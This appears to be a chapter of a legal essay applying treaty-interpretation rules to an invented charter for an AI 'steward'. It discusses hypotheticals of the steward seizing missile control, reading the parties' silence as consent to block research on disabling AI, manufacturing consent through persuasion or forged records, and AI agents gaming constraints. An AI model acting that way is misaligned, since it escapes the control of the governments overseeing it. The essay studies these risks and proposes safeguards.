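In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (Second Phase)* (1950), the International Court of Justice held, by eleven votes to two, that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member of a treaty commission when one side refused to name its own representative. The Court admitted that the words, taken literally, did not completely exclude appointing the third member first. But in their natural meaning, each side would name its representative, the two sides would then look for a third member, and the Secretary-General would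 step in only if they could not agree on one. The Court construed the Secretary-General's power strictly because it came solely from the parties' agreement. They had granted it for a disagreement over whom to choose, and a complete refusal to take part was much more serious. The appointment would also have produced a commission of two, when the treaties provided for three.

The Court recognised that the three governments were responsible for breaking their treaties, but considered that their breach did not change the conditions under which the Secretary-General could act. Effectiveness could not justify a meaning contrary to the treaties' "letter and spirit", because the Court's duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them". It noted that a few other treaties expressly provide for a party that refuses to appoint anyone, which suggests that their drafters did not expect interpretation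 to deal with such a refusal. The outcome was uncomfortable, since the three governments avoided a ruling on their conduct by disobeying the clause that provided for one.

### What separates the two cases

The kind of treaty is part of the explanation. The European Convention, which the European Court called a "lawmaking treaty", protects individuals, whereas the procedure in the peace treaties depended on what particular governments had agreed to. But an interpreter cannot determine from the kind of treaty alone how far its purpose can carry a reading.

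Miles's conditions for reading an unstated term into a treaty give a better answer. The term must be derived from the express terms, be consistent with them, be necessary, and suit the nature of the treaty. The two cases differ in whether the unstated term is consistent with the text. A right to bring a claim is compatible with every word of Article 6, but a commission of two contradicts a clause that prescribes three members. Necessity does not distinguish the cases, because the commissions needed their members as much as Golder needed access to a court. On this view, an interpreter can use purpose to add what the words take for granted, but not to remove or replace a condition they lay down.

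The test is weak where its result depends on how the reader describes the gap, as it can. The International Court called the governments' refusal a default for which the treaties had made no provision, which sounds more like silence than a condition. A lawyer in 1950 could have argued, much as the European Court did later, that a promise of binding decisions is worthless if one side can prevent them by refusing to take part. The judges in Golder's case could have treated the express references to courts in other articles as a sign that the drafters had deliberately left access to a court out of Article 6. The test works well when a treaty fixes a number, a sequence or a prohibition, but less well when the dispute is about what silence means, as it was in 2026, when the International Court considered a right to strike that a labour convention does not mention.

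The cases also differ in who stood to gain. The European Court gave individuals a right against their governments, while the International Court would have had to give an official more power than the parties had granted. The 1950 ruling is the closer precedent for an AI charter, because the steward would also get its powers only from the parties' agreement.

### Two purposes in one preamble

Both kinds of gap appear in the invented charter. Article 1 obliges the steward to prevent catastrophic harm but does not mention watching for it. The steward cannot prevent a harm it does not see coming, so the duty implies some ability to watch, much as the right to a hearing implied access to a court. Article 2, by contrast, forbids interference in political life and makes no exceptions. A steward that relied on the preamble to add "unless peace requires it" would be revising the charter. Any permission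 to release the candidate's letters must come from Article 3.

Purpose is harder to use when a preamble names two purposes, here peace and human control of the future. Suppose two parties are hours from a nuclear exchange and the steward can lock both governments out of their own missile systems. Article 1 requires it to "prevent" catastrophic harm. The ordinary meaning of "prevent" can be strong, making something impossible, as a locked gate prevents entry, or weak, making it less likely, as a road safety campaign prevents accidents by persuading people to drive more carefully.

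A reader who puts peace first will choose the strong meaning and conclude that the steward must lock the missiles, because warnings may fail. A reader who puts human control first will choose the weak meaning, under which the steward should warn, mediate and expose false alarms but leave the decision to the governments. This reader might even argue that Article 1 forbids the lockout, because an AI system's seizure of two countries' armed forces is itself a catastrophic harm. Whether Article 1 requires or forbids the lockout would then depend on which purpose the reader puts first.

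The principle of effectiveness does not settle which reading is right, because each reader can appeal to it. One can argue that a duty to prevent harm means little if the steward may not intervene to stop a missile attack, and another that a promise of human control means little if it lapses in the first emergency. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise that several readings can satisfy the principle yet favour different parties. They expect that states would want their own AI agents to give some weight to national interests when choosing among such readings. A steward that served all the parties would have to choose a reading without such an instruction.

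For treaties with several purposes, Dörr recommends taking all of them into account and preferring the one that best fits the wording and structure. In the missile case, this supports a middle course in which the steward would warn and mediate first, lock the missiles only if that failed, and return control as soon as the danger had passed. Neither purpose would fail entirely, and "prevent" can be read this way. But the charter has no wording on the order of these steps or on returning control. A judge who followed the 1950 opinion could fairly object that the steward had written those conditions itself.

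### What drafters can do about it

The parties could rank the two purposes, for example by adding: "Where these aims conflict, keeping humanity in charge shall prevail." This would settle the missile case, since the steward would have to leave the decision to the governments. However, the ranking would treat a one-hour lockout that saved millions of lives the same as a permanent takeover. Some parties would find that unacceptable, and negotiators who could not agree might well leave both aims unranked in the preamble.

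Another option is to state a purpose for each article. Article 1 could begin "In order to preserve peace" and Article 2 "In order to keep political decisions in human hands". The steward then could not use the aim of peace to weaken Article 2. Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention refers to the purpose of the treaty as a whole, so the charter should specify that each article's purpose takes priority in reading that article. The charter would still need a rule for conflicts between articles. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest explicit hierarchies of norms and separate interpretive principles for different parts of a treaty. They think AI agents could work with much longer and more detailed treaties than states have usually written, though they concede that a longer text may contain more ambiguities.

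Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a text that constrains AI systems without explaining what the constraints are for risks "governance misspecification", in which the constraints are only proxies for what the parties want and the AI finds loopholes around them. A charter would run this risk if its drafters, worried about conflicting purposes, stated none and only listed what the steward may not do. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives some support to the warning. It describes a recurring tendency of AI agents to game measurements with shortcuts that only appear to achieve the goal, and quotes a prediction that an AI told to maximise profit legally would find new hacks, some of them beyond human comprehension.

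The warning is sound, but a stated purpose closes a loophole only if the treaty's words allow that reading. Suppose Article 2 banned the steward only from publishing political information in the sixty days before an election. The steward could release the letters sixty-one days before the vote, and under the Vienna rules no preamble could extend the ban to cover that day. A broad word such as "interfere", combined with a stated purpose, would protect the parties better than a precise rule with a preamble.

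Maas and Olasunkanmi are also writing about treaties that restrict AI agents, whereas the charter would give the steward powers as well. A generous reading of purpose makes restrictions harder to evade, but it also widens powers. The parties could therefore provide that the preamble may support a broader reading of the steward's limits but never of its powers. The Vienna rules contain no such default, although the International Court's strict reading of the Secretary-General's power comes close. Under this provision, the steward could not rely on "preserve peace" to justify locking governments out of their missiles. The parties would have to grant that power in plain words if they wanted the steward to have it.

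## What the parties agree and do after signing

The parties can also settle a doubt about the charter after signing it. Suppose all of them declare, a year later, that publishing accurate information to change the result of an election is interference under Article 2. Under Article 31(3), the steward would have to take that declaration into account, as it would a practice showing the same agreement. According to Dörr's commentary, *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, the parties' present consensus may in some cases override an original understanding that had seemed perfectly clear.

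The Convention does not specify whose conduct counts or how to recognise an unwritten agreement. The fullest guidance is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), thirteen short statements with a long commentary on the case law. The UN General Assembly took note of them in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) and drew them to the attention of everyone who interprets treaties, but this did not make them binding.

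### Agreement, practice and weaker evidence

A subsequent agreement is a common act by all the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it. It can be as informal as an exchange of letters. The parties need not make it legally binding, publish it or register it with the United Nations.

In 1995 the fifteen governments of the European Union used such an agreement to name their currency. The treaty called it the "ecu", but the governments declared that this was a generic term and that the currency would be called the euro. A reader could not have reached that name from the ordinary meaning of "ecu". The governments described their decision as the "agreed and definitive interpretation" of the treaty.

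Subsequent practice consists of separate acts that together show that the parties interpret the treaty the same way. These acts may be laws, court judgments, official letters or statements at a conference. In a 2008 case under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the United States argued that separate acts by the three member states amounted to a subsequent agreement. The tribunal disagreed because it found no common act, but it held that the same evidence established agreement through subsequent practice.

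A practice that only some of the parties follow is a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 and carries less weight. Conduct in bad faith does not count, since the International Law Commission does not regard a manifest misapplication of a treaty as an application of it. A merely practical arrangement between the parties does not count either, because they have not taken a position on what the treaty means.

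### How many parties must agree

All the parties must agree, but a party can do so by accepting what others do, without acting itself. The Commission explained in 1966 that it had left the word "all" out of the rule on practice only to avoid suggesting that every party had to take part.

Tribunals apply this standard with different degrees of strictness. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights relied on "practically universal agreement" among the European Convention's parties, despite two possible exceptions. A WTO panel was much stricter in 2006, when it considered that even if 76 members calculated import duties in the same way, this would show only that many members differed from the United States. The International Court of Justice was also strict in 2014, when it gave no such weight to whaling resolutions that Japan had not supported. In the right-to-strike case of 2026, states disputed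 what practice under the 1948 labour convention showed.

Parties that apply a treaty differently may still agree on its meaning, if they all think it leaves them a choice. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions provides that medical units "shall" display the red cross or an equivalent emblem. In Afghanistan, armed groups targeted marked vehicles, so Germany and five other states covered the emblems. The International Law Commission thinks this practice may support a reading that gives states some discretion in exceptional circumstances. Practice can therefore make a "shall" less strict, which matters for a charter whose first two articles depend on that word.

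### Whose conduct counts

A state's practice can come from its government, parliament or courts. Junior officials' conduct can also count if it is unequivocal and the government should know about it but does not contradict it within a reasonable time. For example, French tax officials did not collect tax on the pensions of retired staff of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. An arbitral tribunal accepted that this could be relevant practice, but gave more weight to contrary statements by the French government.

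The conduct of private persons does not count as a state's practice unless they are exercising that state's functions. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal considered settlements between Iran's central bank and American commercial banks. It attributed the central bank's conduct to Iran but refused to attribute the commercial banks' conduct to the United States, so the settlements were not a practice of both parties.

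Private conduct can still matter because of how a government responds to it. Members of the Masubia tribe had long used an island in the Chobe River, on the border between today's Namibia and Botswana. Their presence alone did not prove what either state thought the treaty meant. The International Court would treat it as practice only if one side's authorities believed it reflected the treaty border and the other side's authorities knew of that belief and accepted it.

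### When silence counts as acceptance

Silence may count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The test comes from a 1962 case in which Cambodia and Thailand both claimed the temple of Preah Vihear. A map the French made when they ruled Cambodia placed the temple on the Cambodian side. The International Court held that Thailand had accepted the line on the map by raising no objection for many years.

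A court of arbitration reasoned similarly in 1977 about islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Chile had publicly exercised authority over them, and its only possible basis for doing so was its boundary treaty with Argentina. Argentina knew this was happening and did not protest, so the arbitrators took its silence as some confirmation of Chile's reading of the treaty.

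A state is more likely to have to respond if another party has notified it of a practice, or if it belongs to a forum where the parties discuss that practice. It does not have to keep track of every foreign judgment and parliamentary debate. There is also a strong presumption that a state does not give up territory by staying silent. When Nigeria ran schools, police and health services in an area that belonged to Cameroon under earlier agreements, the International Court of Justice asked whether Cameroon had actually accepted a transfer of the territory, and found that it had not.

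The International Law Commission is especially cautious about the independent experts who monitor many human rights treaties. Under its conclusion 13, their pronouncements are not themselves the parties' practice, and interpreters may not presume that a silent party accepts them. In a 2008 draft, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, had suggested that its own body of decisions, or the parties' acquiescence in them, could count as subsequent practice. Some states objected, and the committee dropped the claim.

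Experts can nevertheless prompt an agreement. In 2002 another committee found a right to water in the covenant on economic and social rights, and in 2015 the General Assembly adopted the same definition without a vote. In the Commission's view, this amounted to an agreement only if all the covenant's parties accepted the reading when they let the resolution pass. Likewise, parties to the AI charter would not adopt the opinions of an expert body set up under it merely by filing them without comment.

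### When an abstention is not a veto

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires most Security Council decisions to have the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. A state that abstains does not obviously concur. The French text is more explicit, requiring the votes of "tous les membres permanents" ("all the permanent members"). Article 18, on the General Assembly, counts only members "present and voting", a phrase the drafters did not use for the Council. On the text alone, an abstention by a permanent member should block a decision just as a vote against it would.

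From its early years, though, the Council did not count a permanent member's abstention as a veto. In 1970 it asked the International Court about the consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained.

The Court rejected the argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*. It relied on many years of rulings by the Security Council's presidents and on the positions of the Council's members, especially the permanent ones, who had "consistently and uniformly" treated voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution. UN members had generally accepted this practice, which continued after an amendment to Article 27 took effect in 1965.

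This was unusually good evidence because the votes were public and the abstentions came from the permanent members, whose consent Article 27(3) protects. These members also gave up very little, since any of them could still vote against a proposal. The evidence was weaker for the other members, because "generally accepted" does not mean that every state had accepted the practice, and the Court relied partly on the practice of the organisation as a whole.

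### Where interpretation ends

Some lawyers think the Namibia opinion shows that practice had changed Article 27(3), not just clarified it. The International Court did not say that it had changed. The distinction between change and clarification matters because a treaty's amendment procedure may require the approval of national parliaments. If governments can change a treaty by practice, they can avoid that procedure.

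The Commission's 1966 draft contained an article that would have expressly allowed the parties to modify a treaty through practice. The Vienna conference deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many writers believe that the conference only wanted to leave the question open. The 2018 conclusions say that interpreters should presume the parties mean to interpret their treaty through practice rather than amend it, and that states and courts have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty this way.

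Despite the presumption, parties can make quite a large change to a treaty and call it interpretation, as the euro example shows. The International Law Commission observes that states and courts let the parties' later agreements go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words, partly because they are reluctant to call such agreements amendments.

The European Court of Human Rights has said more openly that states' practice can amend a treaty. Article 2 of the European Convention expressly permitted the death penalty. By 2010, all but two of the member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances and were observing a moratorium on executions. The judges found this "strongly indicative" that the states had amended Article 2. The WTO's Appellate Body, by contrast, refused to accept interpretations that would modify a treaty obligation. The Commission concludes from such cases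 that whether practice can amend a treaty depends first on the treaty itself. The drafters of an AI charter could therefore provide that no practice, however uniform, may amend it.

### A note issued in the middle of a lawsuit

NAFTA, which Canada, Mexico and the United States have since replaced, allowed foreign investors to sue a government before an arbitral tribunal. Article 1105 required governments to give those investors' investments treatment in accordance with international law, including "fair and equitable treatment". Pope & Talbot, an American timber company with mills in British Columbia, sued Canada over its lumber export quotas.

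In April 2001 the tribunal held that the promise of fairness went beyond customary international law. An investor could therefore win without proving the serious misconduct traditionally required under custom. The tribunal found that Canadian officials had breached Article 1105 in how they reviewed the company's records.

On 31 July 2001, before the tribunal had decided on damages, the three countries' trade ministers issued a note as NAFTA's Free Trade Commission. They stated that Article 1105 guaranteed only the minimum standard of customary law and that "fair and equitable treatment" required nothing more. NAFTA made the Commission's interpretations binding on tribunals. Canada, the defendant, had thus helped to narrow the rule that the tribunal had just ruled it had broken.

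In its damages award of May 2002, the Pope & Talbot tribunal said that, if it had to decide, it would call the note an amendment rather than an interpretation, because the article referred to "international law" and the drafting papers did not persuade it that the negotiators had meant only customary law. It did not need to decide, since it found that Canada's conduct also breached the customary standard. It awarded the company less than half a million US dollars. Later tribunals, including those in the ADF and Methanex cases, accepted the note as binding.

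The later tribunals had the better legal argument. All the parties had agreed to the note, they had called it an interpretation, and NAFTA made such interpretations binding. But their agreement did little to protect investors, because every government that signed the note was also a potential defendant.

The same problem could arise under the AI charter. The governments of all the parties might declare that the steward does not "interfere" when it publishes damaging facts about opposition candidates. A reader applying the Commission's presumption would start by treating this declaration as an interpretation. Yet the opposition parties and voters whom Article 2 protects would have had no say, and every government that signed would benefit.

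### Binding interpretations by majority

Unanimity also has the opposite drawback, because a single party can block an agreement. Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding treaty addresses this by allowing three quarters of the members to adopt an interpretation that binds them all. Only the organisation's two highest bodies, the Ministerial Conference and the General Council, have this power. For most of the trade agreements, they must act on a recommendation from the specialised council that oversees the agreement. Members may not use the power in a way that undermines the amendment procedure.

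The members never used this power in the organisation's first twenty-five years. An informal agreement proved more useful in a dispute over an American ban on clove cigarettes. A WTO agreement requires governments to leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing certain product rules and enforcing them. In 2001, ministers meeting in Doha agreed by consensus that this normally means at least six months, but the United States left only three. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that the ministers had not followed the procedure in Article IX:2. It still treated their decision as a subsequent agreement under the Vienna rules and ruled against the United States on this point.

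A three-quarters rule in a charter with 120 parties would let 90 of them impose a reading on the other 30. That may be acceptable on questions such as how much notice the steward must give before closing a laboratory. It is riskier for the meaning of "interfere", since the majority could loosen the limit that protects the minority's elections. The charter could let three quarters of the parties adopt readings that narrow the steward's powers, but require unanimity or a formal amendment for any that widen them.

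### Ten years without an objection

Suppose the steward decides that experiments to make animal viruses more contagious in people could cause a catastrophe. For ten years, it relies on Article 3 to stop laboratories from buying the materials they need for these experiments, and no party objects. The steward then blocks research into ways of disabling advanced AI systems. It argues that, by staying silent, the parties have accepted that Article 3 lets it close any field of research it considers dangerous.

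The steward could rely on the fact that the restriction was public and, like Chile's acts on the islands, could only have been based on the treaty. It could also cite Gardiner's argument, which the International Law Commission quotes, that when states entrust activities to an organisation, the way it carries them out can be practice under the treaty. But Gardiner adds that other factors may be needed to show that the parties agree, and they are missing here.

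Chile was a party to the boundary treaty, so its conduct showed how one party read the treaty, and Argentina could accept that reading by silence. The permanent members whose abstentions supported the Namibia opinion were also parties to the treaty in question, the UN Charter. The steward is not a party to the AI charter, so ten years of its decisions show only the steward's own reading of Article 3.

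The parties' silence does not fill this gap, because they could have many reasons for it. Some may have no virus laboratories. Others may have welcomed the restriction without considering its legal basis, and a few may not have wanted to quarrel with a system they depended on for their safety. At most, their silence suggests that they accepted this particular restriction. If they had all passed laws to enforce it and cited Article 3, those laws would be the parties' own practice, though they would still prove little about research into disabling AI.

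Principle also supports excluding the steward's conduct. The parties' later agreement carries special authority because they made the treaty. If the steward's conduct counted as well, the steward could widen its powers through its own conduct, and its legal case would grow stronger the more often it exceeded its mandate. An organisation's own practice can carry some weight in interpreting its founding treaty, but the Commission keeps it separate from the parties' practice.

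The existing rules leave one dangerous gap, because conduct by a non-state actor can count as a state's practice if the actor is exercising that state's functions. Suppose every party hired the steward to run its office for licensing research. The steward could then refuse the same applications in 120 countries, and the records would appear to show a uniform practice of all the parties. The charter should provide that nothing the steward does counts as the practice of a party, even when it acts on that party's behalf.

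### Forged records and manufactured consent

Even a rule that counts only the parties' conduct depends on reliable evidence of that conduct. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss a warning by the international lawyers Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis that someone could forge records of state practice or flood them with misleading material. Under the charter, a forger might invent a letter in which a ministry accepts the steward's view of Article 3. Someone else might publish thousands of minor official statements that all use "interfere" in the narrow sense, so that a few genuine objections are hard to find.

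The informality of the Vienna rules makes both easier. An agreement needs no particular form, the parties need not publish it, and junior officials can contribute to practice. These rules suit foreign ministries whose staff know one another and can telephone to check a letter, but they are much less suitable for an AI system that collects its evidence from documents online.

A persuasive steward could bring about the agreement that it later cites, without forging anything. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading a donor differs from persuading a foreign ministry's lawyers, who have time, colleagues and instructions. But ministries also respond to public opinion, and a superintelligent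 steward would be much more persuasive than the systems in that study.

An agreement obtained in this way would also be hard to undo. The parties can replace an earlier reading together, but the International Law Commission says that good faith normally prevents one party from simply disowning a shared interpretation on which others rely. The Vienna Convention's rule on fraud would probably not help, because Article 49 protects a state that concluded a treaty because of fraud by "another negotiating State", and the steward is not a state.

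The drafters could protect the evidence with an official register. Each party would sign its statements cryptographically and confirm them through a second channel, and the steward could rely only on statements in the register. This would deal with most forgeries. It would also reduce flooding if only foreign ministries could make entries.

A stricter rule would accept only express joint statements by all the parties. The steward could no longer piece together an agreement from scattered laws and letters, as the United States did in the 2008 NAFTA case. The charter could add that silence is never consent. The ten years of restrictions on virus research would then have no effect on the meaning of Article 3, and no government would have to study thousands of the steward's decisions to find any it needed to protest.

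These rules would make the charter less adaptable. If the UN Charter had contained them, a permanent member's abstention might still block a Security Council decision, because the members never issued a joint statement on abstentions. Parties to an AI charter could accept this limit for the steward's powers while still settling minor matters, such as the format of the steward's reports, through ordinary practice.

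Neither the register nor the stricter rules would stop the steward from persuading governments, because 120 ministers could sign an authentic, express and joint statement that it had talked them into. The charter would need separate rules for that, which could forbid the steward to advise governments on the extent of its own powers and make any reading that widens those powers lapse after a few years unless the parties adopt it again.

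## Drafting records as a supplement

Drafting records show how the parties arrived at a treaty's text. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention gives these records a smaller role than later agreements and practice, which show how the parties understood the treaty after signing it. An interpreter may always consult the records, but may use them to determine the treaty's meaning only in limited circumstances.

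### How Article 32 works

The interpreter first looks for a meaning using everything in Article 31. If the result is clear and reasonable, the interpreter may consult the drafting records to confirm it, without meeting any further condition. Le Bouthillier (2011), in *Article 32 Supplementary means of interpretation*, notes that tribunals use Article 32 most often in this way, since a ruling is more persuasive if the drafting history agrees with it.

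Drafting records can determine a treaty's meaning in only two situations. The first is when interpretation under Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous, supporting two conflicting readings, or obscure, supporting none. For example, Indonesia and Malaysia disputed a treaty line that ran "across" the island of Sebatik, and the International Court of Justice accepted that "across" could mean the line stopped at the coast or continued out to sea. Tribunals seldom admit to finding such ambiguity.

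In the second situation, applying Article 31 leads to a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result. Waldock had in mind a drafting error whose wording makes sense but defeats the treaty's aim. Such cases are rare, because an interpreter who reads the words in light of their purpose will usually avoid an absurd result without the records. In 1961 the Court considered a declaration in which Thailand renewed its acceptance of the old Permanent Court's jurisdiction, although that court no longer existed. The judges took Thailand to mean the present Court, because Thailand knew the old one was gone and could have had no other purpose.

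Article 32 has no rule for an interpreter who consults the records to confirm a clear meaning and finds that they contradict it. Villiger holds that the meaning reached under Article 31 always prevails. Judge Schwebel of the International Court argued in a 1995 dissent that records are equally good evidence of the parties' intention whether they contradict the text or confirm it. Mustafa Yasseen, an Iraqi member of the International Law Commission, expected that an interpreter who preferred the meaning in the records would adopt it without admitting the change.

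### What counts as preparatory work

The Commission left "preparatory work" undefined because a definition might have excluded relevant evidence. Le Bouthillier counts official minutes, successive drafts, delegates' statements, diplomatic exchanges and sometimes the maps that negotiators used. A drafting committee chair's explanation also counts if nobody contested it. Experts' drafts are more controversial because experts do not speak for states. Many writers nevertheless accept the Commission's own drafts and commentaries as preparatory work.

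A document counts as preparatory work only if it existed before the states adopted the treaty, but courts sometimes give weight to later documents too. Elisa Pérez-Vera wrote an explanatory report on the 1980 Hague convention on child abduction after the conference had finished, and admitted that some passages might be partly subjective. Courts around the world have still treated the report as highly authoritative, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Experts’ interpretations of treaties*.

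A government's internal papers are harder to classify. Villiger does not count them as preparatory work if other states did not know about them, but lists them among the other supplementary means that Article 32 allows. Villiger also says that no one can invoke such material unless all the parties concerned were aware of it, which seems to exclude them again. The International Court has been less strict. In a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, it mentioned the United States delegation's report on the conference that drafted the treaty.

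### The American proposal of 1968

At the Vienna conference, the United States tried to give drafting records the same standing as the text. Its spokesman was Myres McDougal, a Yale law professor who had recently published a book on treaty interpretation. McDougal thought interpreters should look for the parties' shared expectations and treat the text as only one important sign of them. The book also gave interpreters a "policing" role, in which they would refuse to enforce expectations that conflicted with the international community's basic policies.

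On 19 April 1968 McDougal proposed merging Articles 31 and 32 into a single unranked list. Interpreters would give the ordinary meaning, later practice, drafting records and anything else relevant whatever weight the case required. McDougal argued that interpreters could not rely on clarity to decide when to use the records, because words may be clear to one judge and unclear to another. The American delegation also noted that the Permanent Court had declared records unnecessary for a clear text in its 1927 *Lotus* judgment, yet had looked at them in that case. Ghana, Italy, Austria and Switzerland were among the states that wanted interpreters to be able to use such materials more freely.

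Ian Sinclair, for the United Kingdom, replied that preparatory work was "almost invariably confusing, unequal, and partial". It recorded only the delegates who had spoken, and some of them had later changed their minds. Sinclair predicted that if the records ranked equally with the text, debate at conferences would never end. Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga, for Uruguay, said that the records generally contained something to support almost any argument, and that many disputes concerned points the parties had never considered. Madagascar feared that a negotiator might insist on a position the other side could never accept, then cite it years later to defeat a clear text.

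Opponents also had newly independent states in mind. A government deciding whether to join an old treaty could read the text, but would find it much harder to master years of minutes from meetings it had not attended.

The committee rejected the American proposal on 22 April. The vote was 66 to 8, with 10 abstentions, according to the summary record, but the committee's own report lists 70 votes against. In 1969 Poland suggested a change in the opposite direction, arguing that the word "confirm" should be removed from Article 32 because a clear text needs no confirmation. It withdrew the suggestion after several delegations objected, and the conference adopted Article 32 by 101 votes to none.

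### Were the drafters hostile to drafting history?

Many lawyers have since taken McDougal's defeat as a rejection of drafting records. Mortenson (2013), in *The Travaux of Travaux*, argues that this gets the history backwards. On this account, the delegates objected to McDougal's plan to use the records to let interpreters pursue good policy in place of what the parties had agreed, but not to the records themselves.

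When the International Law Commission met in 1964, Waldock had removed the provision on using drafting records to confirm a meaning because he believed the other members wanted a stricter draft. Yasseen objected that a text may look clear only because the reader does not know its history. Waldock conceded the point, and the Commission restored the provision by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions. José María Ruda of Argentina had argued, as Poland later did, that a clear conclusion needs no confirmation, but nobody supported him. Just before the 1968 vote, Waldock assured the conference that the Commission had not meant to discourage "automatic recourse to preparatory work".

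Mortenson concludes that interpreters should check the drafting records in every seriously contested case, and that records that don't confirm a reading can lead interpreters to change it. The records may reveal an ambiguity the interpreter missed, or prove a special meaning under Article 31(4). They may also show that the first reading is absurd in light of what the parties were trying to achieve.

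The replies appeared online in *AJIL Symposium* in February 2014. Gardiner (2014) agreed with Mortenson that the conditions in Article 32 apply only to determining a meaning, not to confirming one. Szewczyk accepted the history but asked whether later practice had displaced it. Villiger gives some reason to think so, observing that states and courts have come to treat Article 32 as allowing only limited use of the records, although the Commission had envisaged automatic use.

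Linderfalk (2014), in *AJIL Symposium*, was more critical and objected, among other things, that the argument is circular because it relies on preparatory work to prove the importance of preparatory work. This objection is weaker than it seems. If the word "confirm" in Article 32 is ambiguous, even a strict reader of the article may use the records to settle what it means, and lawyers' long disagreement about the word suggests that it is ambiguous.

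Linderfalk argues more convincingly that the Vienna rules govern how an interpreter justifies a reading, not the order in which they consult the sources. A judge may read the drafting records first, as long as the ruling relies on them only as far as Article 32 permits. That would explain why careful lawyers routinely consult the records without breaking the rules.

Mortenson's history proves that interpreters may always consult the drafting records, but it is weaker evidence that the records can overturn a clear text. In 1966 Waldock called it "essential to discourage attempts" by a party to use preparatory work to dispute a result reached under Article 31. He also told the conference that the Commission had chosen "confirm" over "verify" because "verify" would have brought the records close to the first stage of interpretation. Mortenson reads the 1966 remark as a warning specifically against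 McDougal's approach, but Waldock's words are broader. The more cautious conclusion is that the records can reveal a second meaning the text allows, but can hardly ever supply one it excludes.

### States that were not in the room

In the River Oder case of 1929, the Permanent Court excluded the drafting records of the Treaty of Versailles because three of the states in the dispute had taken no part in the drafting. Poland and six other states disagreed about how far up the river's tributaries an international commission's authority extended, and the answer depended on the treaty.

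The Commission rejected this approach in 1966. It doubted that the ruling reflected what states and tribunals did, and reasoned that a state can ask to see the records before it joins a treaty. Shabtai Rosenne, the Commission's Israeli member, added that in his experience states that joined later readily used the records themselves. Excluding the records could also have the odd result that the same clause means one thing between two founding states and another between a founder and a state that joined later.

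Some writers still prefer the 1929 rule, and an argument from Linderfalk could support them. Later practice must show the agreement of all the present parties, including those that joined late, so Linderfalk infers that interpreters seek the intention of the present parties, not just the original ones. If so, the minutes record the views of only some of the states whose intention matters.

The Commission's answer works only if states that join later can get the records. Le Bouthillier considers it unfair to use records against a state that was refused access to them or did not know they existed. In 1995 Qatar objected to the use of a Saudi draft, saying that nobody had sent Qatar the document. The International Court noted the objection but did not have to rule on it, because it did not rely on the draft.

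An AI charter would make access to drafting records harder in practice, even if every page were public. A small foreign ministry might have several hundred thousand pages of minutes to read and ask an AI system to summarise them. Whoever controlled that system could influence what the state believed it was agreeing to.

### A definition that disappeared

Suppose the fourth draft of the invented charter had included the sentence "'Catastrophic harm' includes the collapse of a national economy." The fifth draft left it out, and the minutes do not explain why. Years later, a banking panic spreads through one of the parties, and the steward wants to freeze all large withdrawals under Article 3. It may do so only if an economic collapse would be a "catastrophic harm to the peoples of the Parties" under Article 1.

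A government that opposes the freeze would say the negotiators considered giving the steward this power and decided against it. This is the most natural inference, since people usually delete what they do not want. A government that supports the freeze would answer that the deleted sentence was unnecessary, because the ruin of a whole economy is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. The drafters might also have worried that a single example would cast doubt on whether unlisted harms, such as floods, counted, or they might have failed to agree and left the problem to their successors.

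The deletion is consistent with all these explanations and proves only that someone raised the subject. In a 1996 ruling, the International Court treated the fact that nobody had proposed a reading during the negotiations as evidence against that reading. Le Bouthillier advises caution with such arguments because records rarely cover an entire negotiation. The argument doesn't apply to the charter, since somebody did propose including economic collapse, and the records don't give the reason it was dropped.

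A similar problem arose over the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which makes it a crime to use "poison" in war. The drafters had deleted a clause on chemical weapons. Lawyers disagreed about whether the deletion showed that the drafters meant to exclude these weapons, or whether "poison" still covered them in one of its dictionary senses. Gardiner argues that if the records do not show a common understanding, they at least confirm that the meaning was uncertain. The treaty resolves such ambiguity in favour of the defendant.

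The charter has no such rule. If the panic threatened to leave millions of people without food, the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic harm" would cover it, and an unexplained deletion could not change that. If people stood to lose their savings but not their lives, the phrase would be ambiguous. The steward could then turn to the records under Article 32, but they would not settle the matter. The 1950 opinion on the peace treaties supports a narrow reading of powers that exist only by agreement, so the steward should probably not impose the freeze. The drafters could make this certain by providing that the steward lacks any power whose existence is in doubt.

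### Every private message

If the steward could find every email, text message and note that any negotiator wrote, they would fill most of the gaps in the official minutes, which leave out corridor conversations and late-night compromises between exhausted delegates. But all this material would still predate the agreement.

The delegations' private reports would not necessarily show what the parties jointly meant. Of the 120 delegations, 15 might have written home that dropping the sentence would keep the steward out of their banks, and 12 that dropping it changed nothing, while the other 93 never mentioned it. The steward would then know more about the drafting than any judge has known about any treaty, but it would still have no common intention to apply. Waldock judged drafting records by how far they prove the parties' "common understanding", and private opinions that the other delegations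 never saw are poor evidence of that.

A huge archive would also strengthen Uruguay's objection. A capable system could find support for almost any reading among ten million messages. Governments without the same archive, or the means to search it, could not tell whether the steward had quoted a typical message or the only one of its kind. Negotiators who expected this would either write less or plant messages for the steward to find.

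The one good argument for using private evidence is that it can expose bad faith. Le Bouthillier suggests that an internal document may be especially relevant when it contradicts what the state that wrote it now claims. If the government demanding the freeze had privately told its negotiators that the deletion ruled out such measures, the other parties could fairly confront it with that message. But the message would show only what one government believed, and that should not change what the charter means for the other 119.

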